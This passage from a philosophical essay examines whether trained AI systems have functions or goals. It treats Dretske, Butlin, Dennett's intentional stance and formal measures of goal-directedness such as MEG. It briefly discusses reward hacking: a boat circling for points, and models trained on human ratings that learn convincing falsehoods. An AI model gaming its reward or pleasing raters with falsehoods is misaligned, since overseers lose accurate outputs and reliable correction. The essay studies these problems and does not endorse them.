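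Learning is a natural candidate for a second such process. The B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014) quotes Skinner's remark that conditioning itself has survival value, since the environment changes from one generation to the next. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts both natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions. Both can build complex abilities that reliably produce an outcome. Butlin applies this idea to machines, where training preserves or modifies combinations of weights in a single system, whereas natural selection makes traits more or less common in a population. On his account, a feature that training has stabilised has the function of producing the effect that stabilised it.

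The comparison with natural selection is inexact because mutations are random, while gradient descent adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that this doesn't matter, because either process lets us distinguish normal from abnormal performance. They seem right about functions, since a selected-effect theory bases a feature's function on why the feature persisted, not on how the variations arose.

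In 1975 Robert Cummins offered a rival account of function that doesn't depend on history. We explain what a whole system can do by what its parts do, and a part's function is its contribution. The heart contributes to the circulation of blood by pumping, so pumping is its function when we are explaining circulation. When we are explaining how a doctor with a stethoscope detects a faulty valve, the heart's function is to make a noise. Philosophers call these causal-role functions. Researchers who switch off part of a network and find that the network no longer recognises pandas have learned something about that part's causal role, and they don't need to know how the part got there.

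Causal-role functions suit the purpose-free view because, once we choose which capacity to explain, a full account of how the system works now would be enough to identify all of them. They are less useful for describing failure. A stopped heart contributes nothing to circulation, so on a strict reading of Cummins it has lost its function. On the selected-effect account, its function is still to pump, and it is failing to do so.

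### Dretske's bird and Butlin's classifier

Functions are cheaper than goals, because a heart has a function but pursues nothing. Fred Dretske proposed an account of when a learned behaviour amounts to an action, which he took to be behaviour governed by thought. Butlin sets out three conditions for an output of type B to be an action:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
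2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. This learning happens partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at things as it explores and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. Because this state correlates with red pellets, pecking in that state brings tasty food, and so learning connects the state to pecking. Dretske says that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

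Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin answers that a thermostat would otherwise count as an agent. A state inside it correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating, but the manufacturer made that connection. Dretske's own example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin admits that his reply doesn't fully justify the requirement, which he accepts for the sake of argument.

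His own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, the image classifier, has patterns of internal activity that correlate with pictures of pandas. It learns to give a high probability to "panda" when such a pattern occurs, and training keeps that connection because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore satisfies all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything; like the heart, it performs a function without being an agent.

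Butlin concludes that agents also need instrumental behaviour. They must produce some outputs because those outputs contribute to success later in the same episode, for instance by leading to a state from which reward is available. AlexNet can't learn to do this, since its outputs don't affect which image comes next and its loss concerns only the current image. DQN can, because the temporal-difference error in its learning rule takes account of the state that each action leads to:

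R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The five-cell lamp example shows how credit travels backwards. The lamp is in cell 5, the agent starts each round in cell 2 and happens to move right every time, and every estimate starts at 0. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1, each update replaces the old estimate with R + γQ(s′, a′). In the first round, the moves out of cells 2 and 3 earn nothing and lead to cells with estimates of 0, so their estimates stay at 0. The move out of cell 4 earns the point, and its estimate becomes 1. In the second round, the move out of cell 3 earns nothing but leads to a cell where the best estimate is now 1, so its estimate becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third round, the estimate for the move out of cell 2 becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

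Now suppose that a move left into cell 1 would have earned half a point at once and ended the round. An agent that had tried both directions often enough would still go right from cell 2, since 0.81 is more than 0.5. It makes a move that earns nothing because of what the move leads to. On Butlin's view this history makes the move an action and gives the agent a goal. He applies the test to a range of systems:

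| System | How its outputs come about | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | A learning rule passes credit back to earlier actions | Yes |
| R-Max | It learns a model of its environment and looks ahead a fixed number of steps | Yes |
| Monte Carlo control | It averages the total reward that followed each action over many rounds | Yes |
| Planner | It searches a model that a programmer supplied, and learns nothing | No |
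| Bandit learner | It learns which arm of a machine pays best, but its choices don't change its situation | No |
| AlexNet | It learns to match each image with a label | No |

Butlin's account doesn't count bandit systems as agents, and that includes the two-armed network that REINFORCE trained to choose left. The network's habit still has a function, because training kept it for the rewards it produced. Reinforcement can therefore give a behaviour a function without making the system an agent. A frozen DQN can no longer learn, but it is still an agent on this account because its moves result from the right kind of learning.

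Comparing R-Max with the planner shows how much weight the account places on a system's past. If a programmer gave the planner exactly the model that R-Max had learned, and both used the same search, they would choose the same moves for the same reasons in the everyday sense, but only R-Max would count as an agent. Butlin excludes planners because they have little autonomy, since all their information came from someone else. That is a fair reason to call R-Max more independent, but it is less clear that R-Max therefore has a goal the planner lacks. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin gives more weight to how a system chooses, and argues that reinforcement learning systems which search forward with a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

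Butlin and Turner use "goal" differently, so Butlin's explanation of these agents' actions by their contribution to greater reward need not conflict with Turner's claim that reward is not the optimisation target. Turner asks what a trained system would choose if getting reward and doing the task required different choices, while Butlin asks which effects explain why it acts as it does. Butlin says his account isn't meant to capture having a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, which psychologists test by changing how much an animal values the outcome.

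### What language models have functions for

On the historical view, a language model's function may change from one stage of training to the next. The first stage is next-word prediction, and a feature of the network that survives it has the function of improving predictions of text. Philosophers disagree about whether such a feature could also have a function that concerns the world beyond the text. If it could, the model's internal states might be correct or mistaken about things such as cities and planets.

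Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that next-word prediction gives a model no such function. He imagines developers training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would plausibly predict this language well and could produce convincing new text in it. Since the same kind of training would succeed even when words refer to nothing, Grindrod concludes that the training task concerns only relations between words.

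Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model may need to represent the world in order to predict text. Someone predicting the next word in a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics, so training for prediction could also select for states that track physical facts. They discuss Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A second program could tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered that activity, the predicted moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that training on sequences can produce states that track what the sequences depend on. It's weaker evidence about the world beyond text, because the list of moves fully determines the board, and Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules of Othello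 to a grammar.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) discusses several language models whose internal patterns for colour words have similarities and differences that partly match those between the colours themselves. Williams warns that such matches are easy to find and may be coincidental, or may arise because the patterns match something in the text that in turn matches the colours. To count as representing colours, a model would have to use the match in a way that explains its success at some task. Williams thinks it's a real possibility that models meet this condition, but the inputs and outputs of their tasks seem to be only text.

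Later training may provide a task of another kind. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that models can acquire a connection to the world through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. If raters prefer true replies, training selects for agreement with the facts, and a false reply is a failure by the standard that shaped the model. They also argue that visual input is neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection, since a text-only model could have a function directed at the world, while a model that learned only to match pictures with their captions might lack one.

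Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should make the difference. People began asking whether language models produce meaningful text because the models were so impressive, he argues, and GPT-3 was already impressive before any such fine-tuning. This objection looks weak on a selected-effect theory. A function depends on what selection kept a feature for, and even a brief period of selection can give an old feature a new one. The premise has also aged, since developers now rely much more on training after the initial stage. (Grindrod himself thinks that the outputs of language models are meaningful, but because the words belong to an existing language.)

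A better objection is that raters who can't check a claim may give a convincing falsehood the same score as a truth. Training would then select for replies that please raters, and a false reply that pleased them would do what it was reinforced to do. We would need to know how often and how well the raters checked claims before we could say whether a model has the function of telling the truth.

Butlin denies that a language model is an agent after the first stage of training, because its predictions during that stage have no effect on the text it sees next. Whether training on ratings changes this depends on what we count as one output. Suppose a model writes a 200-word reply, a rater scores the whole reply, and the update makes each word of a good reply more likely. If each word is an output, it affects the input for the next word and receives credit for the final score, much as in Monte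 Carlo control. If the whole reply is one output and the next prompt doesn't depend on it, the training is closer to a bandit problem. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of translation systems, which might favour the second reading. When a model learns by sending commands to a computer and reading what comes back, its outputs affect its later inputs on either reading.

### Purposes that come from the makers

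All these arguments assume that training can give an artefact a purpose of its own. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, takes an older view, on which people impose an artefact's ends from outside. Aristotle held that natural things, such as acorns, contain a source of their own characteristic changes. A wooden bed burns because it's wood, but nothing in the wood is directed at giving people somewhere to sleep. Fourie regards AI systems as artefacts in this sense, with ends that come from the people who design, train and deploy them. These people work on different levels of the system, so the ends can conflict.

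According to Butlin, Dretske went further and thought that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had himself discussed networks that learn. A manufacturer decides what a thermostat will do at each temperature, but DQN's developers set up a score and a learning rule without choosing any particular move.

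Training can therefore reinforce effects that nobody wanted. The boat that circled a harbour instead of finishing its race was doing what it had been rewarded for. The circling was a malfunction if the boat's purpose comes only from its makers, but if its purpose comes from the history of reinforcement, the circling served that purpose and the designers had reinforced the wrong thing. Fourie can still point out that people chose the score and so imposed the end without realising it. But then what people impose may differ from what they intend, and we need the history of training to find out what they imposed.

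In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) list three possible sources for an AI system's purpose without choosing between them: the intentions of its designers, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the aims of the humans and the system taken together. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rates applicants for loans. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases by comparing its scores with those that human assessors had given. The bank wants to know who will repay, but training rewarded agreement with the assessors. If the assessors underrated a certain group of applicants and SmartCredit does the same, its low scores for that group are errors by the bank's standard but correct by the standard of what training reinforced.

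### What the frog's tongue is for

Even when we know a behaviour's history, we may be unable to tell which effect it was for. The usual example is a frog that snaps at passing flies. Its ancestors survived because such snaps put flies in their stomachs. Jerry Fodor pointed out that if all the small, dark, flying things in the frog's habitat are flies, "catches flies" and "catches small, dark, flying things" fit this history equally well as descriptions of the function. "Catches food" fits it equally well too.

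Which of the frog's snaps are errors depends on which function we choose. Snapping at a speck of dirt is an error if the function is to catch flies or food, but not if it is to catch small, dark, moving things. Snapping at a nourishing beetle is an error only if the function is to catch flies, and snapping at a poisonous fly is an error only if the function is to catch food. The theory's main attraction is that it explains errors, so it needs a way to settle which function is the right one.

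Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose between candidate functions. One, which Millikan takes, is to ask which property of the prey made the difference to survival. Catching flies helped the animal's ancestors only because flies contain nutrients, and food of another shape would have helped just as much, so the function is to catch food. Karen Neander instead asks what selection shaped the animal's perception to respond to. Goldstein and Levinstein report her example of toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects and, on her account, represent just that. The two answers can both be true if one concerns the tongue-snap and the other the perceptual state that triggers it, but then "what is it for?" has no single answer until we say which part of the process we mean.

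The same problem is sharper for trained networks. In the lamp case, a rule that gave the point for reaching the lamp and a rule that gave it for reaching cell 5 would have produced the same training record. If we define the function of moving right by the property that determined the score, its function was to reach the lamp under the first rule and to reach cell 5 under the second. Two identical agents with identical training records would then have different functions. When the lamp is in cell 1 and both agents move right, only the agent trained under the first rule makes an error.

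A supporter of the historical view can accept this. The scoring rule can be read in the program, so the difference between the two histories is real and easy to check. But then a behaviour's purpose depends partly on how the rule would have scored situations that never arose, and those scores had no influence on what the agent learned. Alternatively, the supporter can say that the training record leaves the function undetermined. This keeps the purpose tied to what shaped the behaviour, but it does not settle how to judge the behaviour when the lamp moves. Formal work on inferring goals from behaviour has a similar problem, since many goals can fit the same actions.

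The problem also arises for language models. Tracking the facts of physics may have improved a model's predictions of its training text just as much as tracking the patterns of words that those facts produce. Goldstein and Levinstein show how a function directed at the world could arise, but they don't rule out the narrower function that Grindrod describes.

### A duplicate without a history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, would walk and talk as Davidson did but have no ancestors and no past. Selected-effect theories imply that Swampman's heart has no function and, if meaning depends on function, that his thoughts are about nothing. Cappelen and Dever call this an arguably bad result. Butlin accepts a similar result for agency and thinks that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

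A network can have such a duplicate too. The two-armed network had a single weight θ, which reached about 4.6 after a hundred rewarded choices of left. Suppose a random number generator happens to give a new network the same weight. Both now choose left 99 times in 100. In general, for a network with fixed weights,

P(output | weights, input, history) = P(output | weights, input).

Once we know a network's weights and input, knowing its history doesn't help us predict its output. Further training wouldn't make the two networks differ either, provided that they have the same architecture and receive the same updates. History can still help someone who doesn't know the weights, but only as evidence of what they might be, and testing the network's behaviour could provide the same information.

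This is decisive against any claim that selected-effect functions improve predictions from a complete description, but supporters of the historical view can grant it because they are concerned with evaluation. Once the engineers have swapped the payouts, we can say that the trained network's habit of choosing left fails to produce the effect it was reinforced for. The duplicate makes the same choice without failing at anything, because no effect explains why its weight is 4.6. An ordinary copy of the trained network does have its weight because of the weight's effects, since the engineers copied the file because the original worked. In much the same way, an animal inherits a heart that pumped in its ancestors.

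A system's history can make an output an error, but so can its users' purposes. If a zoo finds a randomly generated classifier that recognises pandas and starts to use it, the zoo can complain when the classifier gets one wrong. That standard comes from the zoo's purposes, which may change. History adds a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's present wishes. Biologists need such a standard because organisms have no designer. Engineers need it less because they can measure a system against its designer's purpose, but comparing the two standards helps them locate a fault.

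The boat in the harbour did what training had reinforced but failed by its designers' standard, so the designers needed to change the score. If the agent trained in mazes with red doors goes past a blue door to reach a red object that isn't a door, it fails both by its designers' standard and by the scoring rule. The rule was already correct, so the designers would have to retrain the agent in mazes with doors of several colours.

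## The view that purposes are attributed by an observer

People who play chess against a computer seldom know how its program works or where it came from. They can still expect it to move a threatened rook, because losing the rook would make winning harder. On the third view, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming so helps an observer predict what it will do. The observer doesn't need to know the system's history, and nothing inside the system has to correspond to the goal. This view comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and several groups of researchers have since tried to make it precise enough to use in calculations.

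### The physical, design and intentional stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we start with the state of the machine's parts and use the laws of nature to trace every signal until the machine prints its move. This would work in principle but take an impractical amount of work. From the design stance, we follow the program's instructions and assume that each part will do its job. From the intentional stance, we assume that the computer has certain goals and information, and work out which move would be most rational given both.

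The design stance makes prediction easier but fails when something breaks. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but we need physics to predict what it will do when full of liquid helium. The design stance also relies on a kind of purpose, because we use it to predict that each part will perform its function, but it doesn't require the system to have a goal.

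The intentional stance is riskier than the design stance because it assumes that the design is good as well as in working order. Dennett thought chess players had no better way to predict a computer's moves, since the best programs had become too complex for even their designers to work out the moves from the program. The predictions are the same whether a player says the computer has "beliefs" or "information". Dennett regards the choice of stance as pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving the program, and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

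Dennett (1981) sets out the procedure in *True Believers*. We decide to treat a system as a rational agent, then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want. We predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if the beliefs are true. If a mouse can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese, even if we know nothing about its training. If it goes to the cat, we first suspect that it didn't see the cat, and we give up the assumption of rationality only after many such failures.

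People apply this procedure to some unlikely things. Dennett mentions the claim that clams keep their shells shut until they are convinced that danger has passed, and an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. He argues that attributing a goal still means something, even if we can do it this freely, because a predictive strategy can fail. Astrologers' predictions from dates of birth come true only by luck or because they are vague, whereas treating people as rational predicts their behaviour almost all the time. He concludes that belief is an objective phenomenon, although an observer can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and seeing how well the predictions turn out.

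In a later passage, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines a Martian who can chart the physical course of events but has no notion of belief or desire. The Martian finds it miraculous when a human correctly predicts what someone will do from their beliefs and desires. According to Dennett, the human has used a real pattern that persists through a great deal of physical variation.

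In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests that a goal is worth attributing when it unites behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and a physiologist is unlikely to find anything common to all of them that the animal's other behaviour lacks. Attributing the goal of getting food lets us group them together and make predictions that we couldn't otherwise make. A simple thermostat fails this test because one mechanism explains everything it does.

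Language models seem to be better candidates for the intentional stance. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that the stance is the best available tool for explaining what they do. Dennett's reason for taking it towards chess programs applies more strongly to language models, since nobody wrote the rules they follow.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis is a rule that leads straight from inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will take one of the best actions for that goal, except for random mistakes at some fixed rate. The observer begins by giving the two kinds equal probability and then applies Bayes' rule, which in this case becomes

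P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypotheses, averaged over the possible goals and error rates, and D is the corresponding average for devices.

In the five-cell lamp case, suppose the observer assumes that the system is either an agent that goes to the lamp or a device that moves right, and that either one makes the opposite move one time in ten. In the four training situations, both hypotheses predict a move to the right, so P(agent) stays at 0.5. Then the engineers put the lamp on the left and the system moves left. This move has a probability of 0.9 for the agent and 0.1 for the device, so P(agent) rises to 0.9. A second such move raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

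Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a grid of corridors with balloons of four colours. They moved a triangle along various paths and calculated how well each kind of hypothesis predicted its moves. The four possible goals were the four balloons. The devices responded only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last move, which gives 24 combinations. With four possible moves for each combination, there are 4^24, or about 3 × 10^14, such devices. The odds in the table follow from Orseau and colleagues' figures.

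| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts how the triangle follows the walls without mentioning a goal, although someone watching might say that the triangle wants to avoid them. The triangle that wasted 30 steps still counts as an agent because its balloon was hard to reach. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypotheses predicted this path better than the agent hypotheses if the observer assumed that an agent never changes its goal, but the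 agent hypotheses predicted it far better if the observer allowed for an occasional change.

The result for random movement shows a weakness of the method, which is that comparing two kinds of hypothesis can't show that both are poor. An observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of ¼ would have predicted the 100 random steps slightly better than either kind. The odds of 12 to 1 mean only that the device hypotheses predicted the steps less badly than the other kind did.

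The verdict also depends on which devices the observer considers. The devices in the experiment couldn't register a distant balloon. If they had been able to register their position in the grid, a device with one instruction for each cell could also have followed the direct route, though it would have needed many instructions. If the observer instead counted any computer program as a device, one of these programs would contain a general method for planning a route to any goal, so describing an agent as a device would never require much more than adding that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, which would penalize the planner.

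On this view, whether a system has a purpose is relative to the observer. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is a network that responds to the board without searching ahead, so it is as reactive as a thermostat. But a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

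The treatment of mistakes is less convincing. An average chess player who faces a grandmaster will play many bad moves, some of which look good to anyone who sees only two moves ahead. Assuming that the player is trying to win still helps to predict the player's moves, but an observer who expected either the best move or a random one would miss most of the pattern.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

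MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a gentler model of mistakes, in which worse choices are less likely. They calculate how much better than chance a given goal predicts a system's choices, rather than comparing agents with devices.

They represent the goal as a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome. They then consider every level of success that a system with this goal could have, from the worst possible to the best. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it (the one with maximum entropy), so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

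p_β(d | s) = exp(βU(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(βU(d′, s)).

Here U(d, s) is the expected utility of option d in situation s, and the sum covers all the options. The number β stands for how closely the choices follow the goal. If β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π with respect to U is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log p_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

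where n is the number of options and E_π means the average over the choices that the system actually makes. A task with several decisions has one such term for each, and MacDermott and colleagues add them up.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The predicted probability of going towards the cheese is then e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. This is the best value of β, and it gives an average log-probability of

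0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Predicting 0.7 or 0.9 instead would give −0.53 or −0.54. An observer who knows nothing about the goal gives each direction a probability of ½, and ln ½ = −0.69. The score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the predicted probability approaches 1 as β grows and its logarithm approaches 0, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

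A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a very large negative β predicts this behaviour. Knowing where the cheese is helps the observer just as much whether the mouse seeks it or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident. They mention that systems that do worse than random choice could be given a negative score, for anyone who would rather not call the avoidant mouse directed at the cheese, but they leave this adjustment out for simplicity.

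Rescaling the goal makes no difference. If the utilities are doubled to +2 for getting the cheese and −2 for missing it, halving β gives the same predictions, so the best prediction is as good as before. Adding a constant to both utilities has no effect either, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. A sensible measure needs this property because the units of utility are arbitrary. In inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour, researchers often use the formula without adjusting β. With β fixed at 1, a perfect mouse would have a log-probability of −0.13 for the original utilities and −0.018 for the doubled ones, so it would seem more directed at the cheese just because the units had changed.

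The choice of test situations affects the score, as the lamp case shows. For the agent that always moves right, let U be +1 when a move brings it nearer the lamp and −1 otherwise. In the four training situations every move brings it nearer, so its average score is 0.69 per move. If we give all 20 situations equal weight, only half of its moves bring it nearer and the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict well in one set of situations only because it happens to coincide there with something else. They suggest that testing how behaviour responds to deliberate changes might separate such goals from ones that predict more widely.

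They also tried the measure on a grid where an agent had to reach a corner while occasional gusts of wind pushed it towards a cliff. As they widened the goal region from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because success had become easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its path better than the full reward did. The goal that best predicts a policy's behaviour can therefore differ from the reward for which the policy is optimal.

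One of their theorems shows that the measure can't always separate ends from means. Suppose a mouse's choice today affects next week's meals only through the burrow it reaches tomorrow. Some goal about tomorrow's burrow must then predict the choice at least as well as any goal about next week's meals. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without looking far ahead, but can't tell from the score whether the mouse values the burrow for its own sake or for the meals.

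The observer also has to decide which outcomes a goal may concern. If a goal may concern the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If the observer leaves out the outcome that the system's goal concerns, the score may be low even for a strongly goal-directed system.

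### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that behaviour can always be described in terms of goals. Their framework lets the observer attribute beliefs as well as goals. An attribution consists of an imagined environment, which represents what the system believes about its surroundings, and a signal that marks success in it. The attribution fits a system if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment, which may be quite different from the real one.

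Every system fits at least one such attribution, though it may be trivial. If we imagine an environment where success is impossible, every behaviour has zero probability of success, so every behaviour is optimal, even a stone's. An observer can't use this attribution to predict what the system will do next.

An attribution would be more informative if only one behaviour were optimal for it. An attribution can single out a behaviour in this way exactly when the behaviour is deterministic. To see why random behaviour doesn't qualify, suppose a mouse with cheese on its left goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Its chance of success is a weighted average of its chances if it always went left and if it always went right, so it can't be higher than the better of the two. If the mixture is optimal, always going left and always going right must be equally good, so the mixture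 is not the only optimal behaviour.

McGregor and colleagues imagine an environment in which a deterministic system permanently loses any chance of success if it departs from its actual behaviour, so only that behaviour is optimal. For example, an agent that always moves right might believe that a single move to the left would make success impossible.

These results show that an observer taking the intentional stance cannot test for goals by checking whether a description in terms of goals and beliefs fits a system's behaviour. Some description of this kind always fits, and for a deterministic system it can specify the behaviour exactly. McGregor and colleagues note that this is a challenge for attempts, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, to tell from behaviour whether a system is an agent. Any such attempt has to favour some attributions over others from the start.

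The results also give some support to the purpose-free view, but they don't show that every attribution is as useless as the belief that any other move would be fatal. That belief only restates the policy, whereas "goes to the lamp" specifies 20 moves in four words. On Dennett's view, the value of an attribution depends on how much it predicts for the effort it takes to use. McGregor and colleagues regard their framework's inability to rank attributions as a crucial gap. For example, no attribution in the framework singles out the behaviour of the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, yet the mouse's score of 0.19 shows that the goal of getting cheese helps to predict what it does.

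The beliefs an observer attributes to a system can be good for predicting its actions but poor estimates of what is likely to be true. Suppose a system can't tell whether its first step succeeded. It would need action A to succeed again if the step succeeded, and action B to succeed if the step failed. Even if the chance that it has already succeeded is 0.9, it should choose B, because one success is enough and B secures that success if the first step failed. An observer could describe the system as believing that it has failed, although it has probably succeeded. If a system has unlimited memory, an observer can always attribute to it beliefs that update by Bayes' rule together with the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded.

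### Missing cheese, black holes and other mice

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures of goal-directedness fail even in simple grids. Suppose a mouse wants cheese, but there is none in the grid. Every path is then equally good, and an observer can't tell whether the mouse is searching or wandering. Or suppose the grid contains a black hole instead of cheese, and the hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Moving at random is then an optimal way to reach the hole, so a measure that treats optimal behaviour as a sign of a goal would wrongly imply that the mouse is trying to reach it.

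MacDermott and colleagues can reply that they measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how well a system succeeds. They prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal that it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get in a grid without cheese, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse isn't after cheese. They seem right. A hungry mouse that doesn't know the cheese has gone may search each corner in turn, and "it wants cheese and believes there is some in a corner" would predict its route well. Dennett's procedure and the framework of McGregor and colleagues both allow for such false beliefs, but a score that depends only on whether the mouse can get cheese does not.

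Rajcic and Søgaard think the black hole is a harder case, because the score may depend on how we model the situation. The goal of ending up in the hole favours neither direction, so it predicts no better than chance and should score 0. But the observer may also record which side the mouse entered from. A mouse that always goes left then gets the maximum score for the goal of entering from the left, and the observer has to decide whether that is a sensible goal to consider.

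A more serious objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, may want to eat it now or keep it for later, or may simply want to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how we can distinguish a goal that consists of several conditions from the same goal with one more condition added. An experimenter can rule out some candidates by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first, but there is always another condition to test, and no general rule for when to stop.

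Dennett had already noticed something similar in people. In an example from *True Believers*, a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Dennett argues that language often forces us to state our desires more precisely than we had them, which can mislead us into thinking desires are sentences stored in the head. On his account, the mouse's desire needn't be precise enough to settle every question about cheese. The observer can stop adding conditions once they no longer improve the predictions the observer needs. This answers the objection if we want to predict behaviour in a known range of situations, but it is less reassuring for an engineer who wants to know which of two goals a system will follow in untested situations.

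Adding other agents causes further problems. MacDermott and colleagues model one system in an environment that has no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse that can see what the first one does. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may choose its move with that reaction in mind. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, so the usual causal diagram contains a loop and the calculation no longer works. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but they need strong assumptions about what the players know, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

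An observer can partly avoid this problem with trained systems. A network with fixed weights has a fixed policy, so an observer studying one network can treat the others as part of its environment and calculate a score as before. But the same policy might get a different score if the other networks continued to learn or were replaced by different ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these problems, and from separate objections to classifiers that look for goals inside networks, that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On their account, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, where researchers can study features such as persistence without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They admit that simulations may miss some of the ways people come to use AI systems. They are open to using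 measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable cases.

This conclusion is correct if an objective measure has to give one number for a system, whatever goals, outcomes and situations the observer has in mind. But once these are chosen, the observer doesn't decide how well a model fits the system. Two people who choose the same utility function for the mouse and watch it in the same situations will both calculate 0.19, regardless of their opinions about mice. If one of them prefers a different goal, they can compare how well the two goals predict the mouse's next hundred choices. This is close to what Dennett meant by calling belief objective.

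### Separating ability from willingness

Rajcic and Søgaard themselves mention a proposal that might avoid some of these problems. A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only unused ability as a lack of goal-directedness. They define it as

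GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the system's average result, R₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R* is the best result it could achieve with full use of its abilities.

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, perfect ones average 17 cm, and the model measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm if it fully uses that ability. If it averages 16.2 cm, it scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A model that measures less accurately, and could average at most 16.2 cm, scores 1 if it reaches that average.

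Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing each ability separately. In one test, a language model could measure a simulated block any number of times, with a typical error of 10%, and then had to state the block's height. The researchers used the errors in these answers to calculate how tall a tower the model would build if it measured just as carefully when finding the height was only one step in a larger task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025.

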